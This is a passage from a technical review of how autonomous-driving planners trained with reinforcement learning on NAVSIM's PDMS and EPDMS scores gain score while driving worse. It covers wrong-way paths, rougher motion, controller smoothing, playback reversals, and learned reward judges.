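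The written score also needed a hand-set penalty. With EPDMS alone as the reward, successive plans were often inconsistent, and only 53.8 per cent passed the extended comfort check. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.2 from the reward whenever a plan was inconsistent with the one before it. The last row of the table matches the results with this penalty, so the penalty probably accounts for part of the gain credited to comfort.

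ZTRS also did well when its plans controlled a simulated car. In HUGSIM, which generates new camera images as the car moves, ZTRS outscored a similar planner trained with human demonstrations at all four levels of difficulty. But HUGSIM's score shares several checks with EPDMS, so this result is weak evidence about qualities that neither score measures.

### Training on a score can lower it

Ye, Sun and colleagues (*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, 2026) took a planner that had learned by imitation and trained it for three epochs with PDMS as the planning reward. Progress rose from 81.7 to 88.8 per cent, but PDMS fell from 0.878 to 0.857 because the planner collided and left the road more often. Girgis and colleagues found something similar on NAVSIM-v2, where training on the overall score lowered it.

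Ye and colleagues think the planner learned to make progress first because that was easiest. Progress carries 5/12 of the weight in PDMS and 5/16 in EPDMS. The planner didn't exploit a loophole in the score, because that would have raised it.

Two more epochs of training then used a different reward. It was zero for any path that failed a safety check, and otherwise combined safety with closeness to the human driver's end point. PDMS rose to 0.918, and progress stayed at 88.9 per cent. Training only on the second reward gave a PDMS of 0.897. The best result therefore came from finishing with a reward that differed from the score and drew partly on human driving.

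### Driving the wrong way at no cost

Zhu and colleagues asked whether planners that score higher after such training also drive better. They looked for changes in driving that barely affect PDMS, then checked whether trained planners had made those changes.

One test of the driving score PDMS used 42 pairs of paths in 37 scenes. In each pair, one path followed the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran to one side, against the direction of traffic. Both paths passed the collision and road checks, made nearly equal progress, and had identical results for time-to-collision and comfort. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS between the two paths was about 0.00002.

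NAVSIM's program measures driving direction, but PDMS gives it a weight of zero. The wrong-way paths would have scored 0.16 lower on average if direction had a weight of 2, and 0.80 lower if it were a multiplier. A similar omission let Ubisoft's cars meet every constraint while driving away from their destination.

Searching for paths with a high score can reduce direction compliance, even without further training. On difficult scenes, one round of TOAD's search raised the PDMS of the top-ranked paths by 0.008 but lowered their direction compliance from 0.94 to 0.91. The version of TOAD meant for use also penalizes discomfort and straying from its original proposals. After ten rounds, its direction compliance was 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top-ranked paths.

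### Rougher driving within the limits

A pass-or-fail comfort check has no effect on training if every plan passes. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, plans failed the comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 per cent. One of the check's six parts can't fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. For the human drivers and two planners they examined, even the measurement closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit, so driving could become much rougher before the score changed.

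Some driving did become rougher. Reinforcement learning in recorded traffic raised the planner Plan-R1's score on the nuPlan benchmark by 0.034, but it also raised the average peak in forward jerk by 18 per cent, to 0.9 metres per second cubed. The share of drives passing the comfort check barely changed, so the check can fail to detect such increases. The new peak is still well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13, and the result doesn't show that passengers would suffer from it.

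Thresholds also produce ties. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, an average of about 147 of one planner's 800 candidate paths tied for the highest PDMS. Peak sideways acceleration among the tied paths ranged from about 1 to 6.3 metres per second squared, but the score did not favour the gentler ones.

### A controller that smooths the plan

NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, which differs from the planned path. If a plan zigzags, the controller may follow it only loosely, so the car moves smoothly and passes the comfort check.

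Zhu and colleagues tested this by averaging neighbouring points in the plans of DiffusionDriveV2, another planner trained with reinforcement learning. The averaging removed 70 to 74 per cent of the heading jitter, a measure of how unevenly a planned path turns, but changed average PDMS by less than 0.01.

ReCogDrive-2B, a planner trained with PDMS as its reward, shows the effect clearly. After reinforcement learning, its average peak in planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. The table compares it with NoRD, which also learned by imitation and then trained on PDMS:

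| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B before | ReCogDrive-2B after | NoRD before | NoRD after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| EPDMS of the same plans | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Direction compliance | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and drive (m) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

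A jagged plan isn't necessarily a fault if the controller reliably smooths it. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller can work well together, but the planner's higher score may then depend on that controller.

### The gain that became a loss

The team tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that updates the camera images as the car moves. The planner made a new plan every half second for four seconds, in 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed in them. The two test conditions differed only in how the car followed each plan. In one, NAVSIM's controller followed the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator set the car to exactly the position and speed planned for half a second later.

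| Planner | PDMS change with controller | PDMS change with playback |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

The changes compare each planner before and after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, without and with its search. Qwen-Drive's reward was a variant of PDMS with an extra term for staying near the recorded path. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

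Repeated planning seems to cause the damage. When the team executed only Qwen-Drive's first plan, its score differed by just 0.005 between the controller and playback. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of its plans had the car slowing between half a second and one second ahead, yet the car usually sped up.

Suppose the car is moving at 5 metres per second, and the plan is to reach 7 after half a second and then slow to 6. Playback puts the car at 7. The planner then makes a new plan that also starts by speeding up, perhaps to 9. Each new plan replaces the previous one before the car gets to the slowdown. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. The controller may prevent this by damping each burst of speed, but Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated the cause.

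The reversal shows that a higher PDMS under one controller is weak evidence about driving under another. Playback is less realistic than the controller because it lets a car reach its planned speed instantly, so the reversal doesn't show that these planners would fail on a real road. The test also used short, unusually difficult scenes and only one trained copy of each planner.

### A planner that improved on most measures

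NoRD shows that training on the score doesn't have to make other qualities worse. Direction compliance, lane keeping and heading jitter all improved, and the planner improved under both ways of executing plans. It had more room to improve because it started with the lowest score of the planners that went through reinforcement learning. Its progress score rose because 92.3 per cent of its plans passed the safety multipliers, up from 81.7 per cent. Progress hardly changed among the plans that passed.

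NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving. Zhu and colleagues think this may keep it from producing jagged plans, but nobody has tested that explanation. ZTRS also chooses from fixed paths, yet its successive plans often conflicted, so a fixed set doesn't prevent every kind of inconsistency.

Zhu and colleagues didn't train the same planners on a hand-tuned sum, so their results don't show that a written score is a worse reward. The planners did better on the requirements that PDMS enforces strictly, at least under the controller used for scoring. ReCogDrive-2B, for example, stayed on the road in 91 per cent of the WorldEngine scenes, up from 66 per cent. The problems came from what the score left out, where it was flat, and what happened to a plan before it was measured. A temporal-logic rule or a required limit can have the same faults, although these experiments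 tested neither.

A written score makes some faults easier to find. Its parts have names and known weights, so the team could calculate the effect of a direction check without retraining anything.

### Adding checks and removing thresholds

EPDMS adds the direction check that PDMS lacks, and this seems to help. When TOAD searched for high scores on an objective that included direction, average direction compliance rose slightly, from 0.993 to 0.994 on recorded scenes and from 0.937 to 0.939 on synthetic ones.

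The full two-stage test also removed the apparent gains of three planners. ReCogDrive-2B's combined score changed by −0.008, within the margin of error, and the share of its plans passing extended comfort on recorded scenes fell from 76 to 33 per cent. NoRD still gained 0.079. So EPDMS is better at telling apart planners trained on PDMS, but this doesn't show that it would stay reliable if planners were trained on it. EPDMS also has thresholds, and 269 of the 450 difficult scenes still had ties for the highest score.

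A continuous comfort measure would remove some of those ties. Zhu and colleagues rescored existing plans with three such measures. The strictest scored each plan by the channel closest to its limit, much like the smallest margin in signal temporal logic. DiffusionDriveV2 scored above its predecessor under all three, and kept 65 to 75 per cent of its lead under the strictest. These measures still apply to motion the controller has already smoothed, and nobody trained a planner on them. The team recommends also reporting how rough the requested path is, and repeating the whole check after training on any revised score.

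### Learned judges

Fixed rules can also penalise good driving. A driver who moves half a metre sideways to pass a stopped car may fail the lane-keeping check, while one who waits behind the car satisfies it. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 pairs of paths involving this kind of trade-off, each made up of a human drive and an alternative. They trained a vision-language model to pick the better path from camera images, a map and two of the EPDMS checks. The model's choice matched a human judge's on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 41.4 per cent for EPDMS.

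The figure for EPDMS is low partly because the team looked for scenes where it seemed to misjudge human drivers. The paper's main author labelled all the test pairs alone and preferred the human drive in 78 per cent of them. Always choosing the human drive would therefore have matched these labels more often than the model did, although the model was not told which drive was human. Swapping the order of the two paths changed the model's choice in 18 per cent of pairs. The model is also not given a sequence of images, which can cause errors when a traffic light changes. Song and colleagues tested the model as a judge and did not test it as a reward.

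Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, did train planners with a learned judge. Their model predicts the parts of PDMS from a camera image and adds two scores. Command following covers another omission in PDMS, which can give a high score to a car that drives safely past its turning. Legality covers red lights and solid lines. The team tested several rewards on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes:

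| Reward | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the judge | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS computed from rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus the judge's two new scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The judge was useful when a program couldn't compute PDMS, and its extra scores added a little when a program could. But comfort fell each time the driving score rose. This fits the finding about thresholds, since, as Chen and colleagues note, nearly all the paths in their data pass the comfort check.

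The judge is also limited by the labels it was trained on. Its PDMS labels come from the rules themselves, and its legality labels come from a larger vision-language model. It matched the collision labels in only 81 per cent of test cases. Using it to choose among four plans from another planner raised PDMS from 0.903 to 0.905, while perfect choices would have raised it to 0.930.

A planner trained on a learned score can also exploit the scoring model's errors. Ang and colleagues try to limit this by repeatedly retraining the scoring model on the planner's latest paths, with the true PDMS components as labels, and by penalising large changes in the paths the planner proposes. This keeps the learned score close to the written one, so the learned score still omits whatever the written score leaves out.
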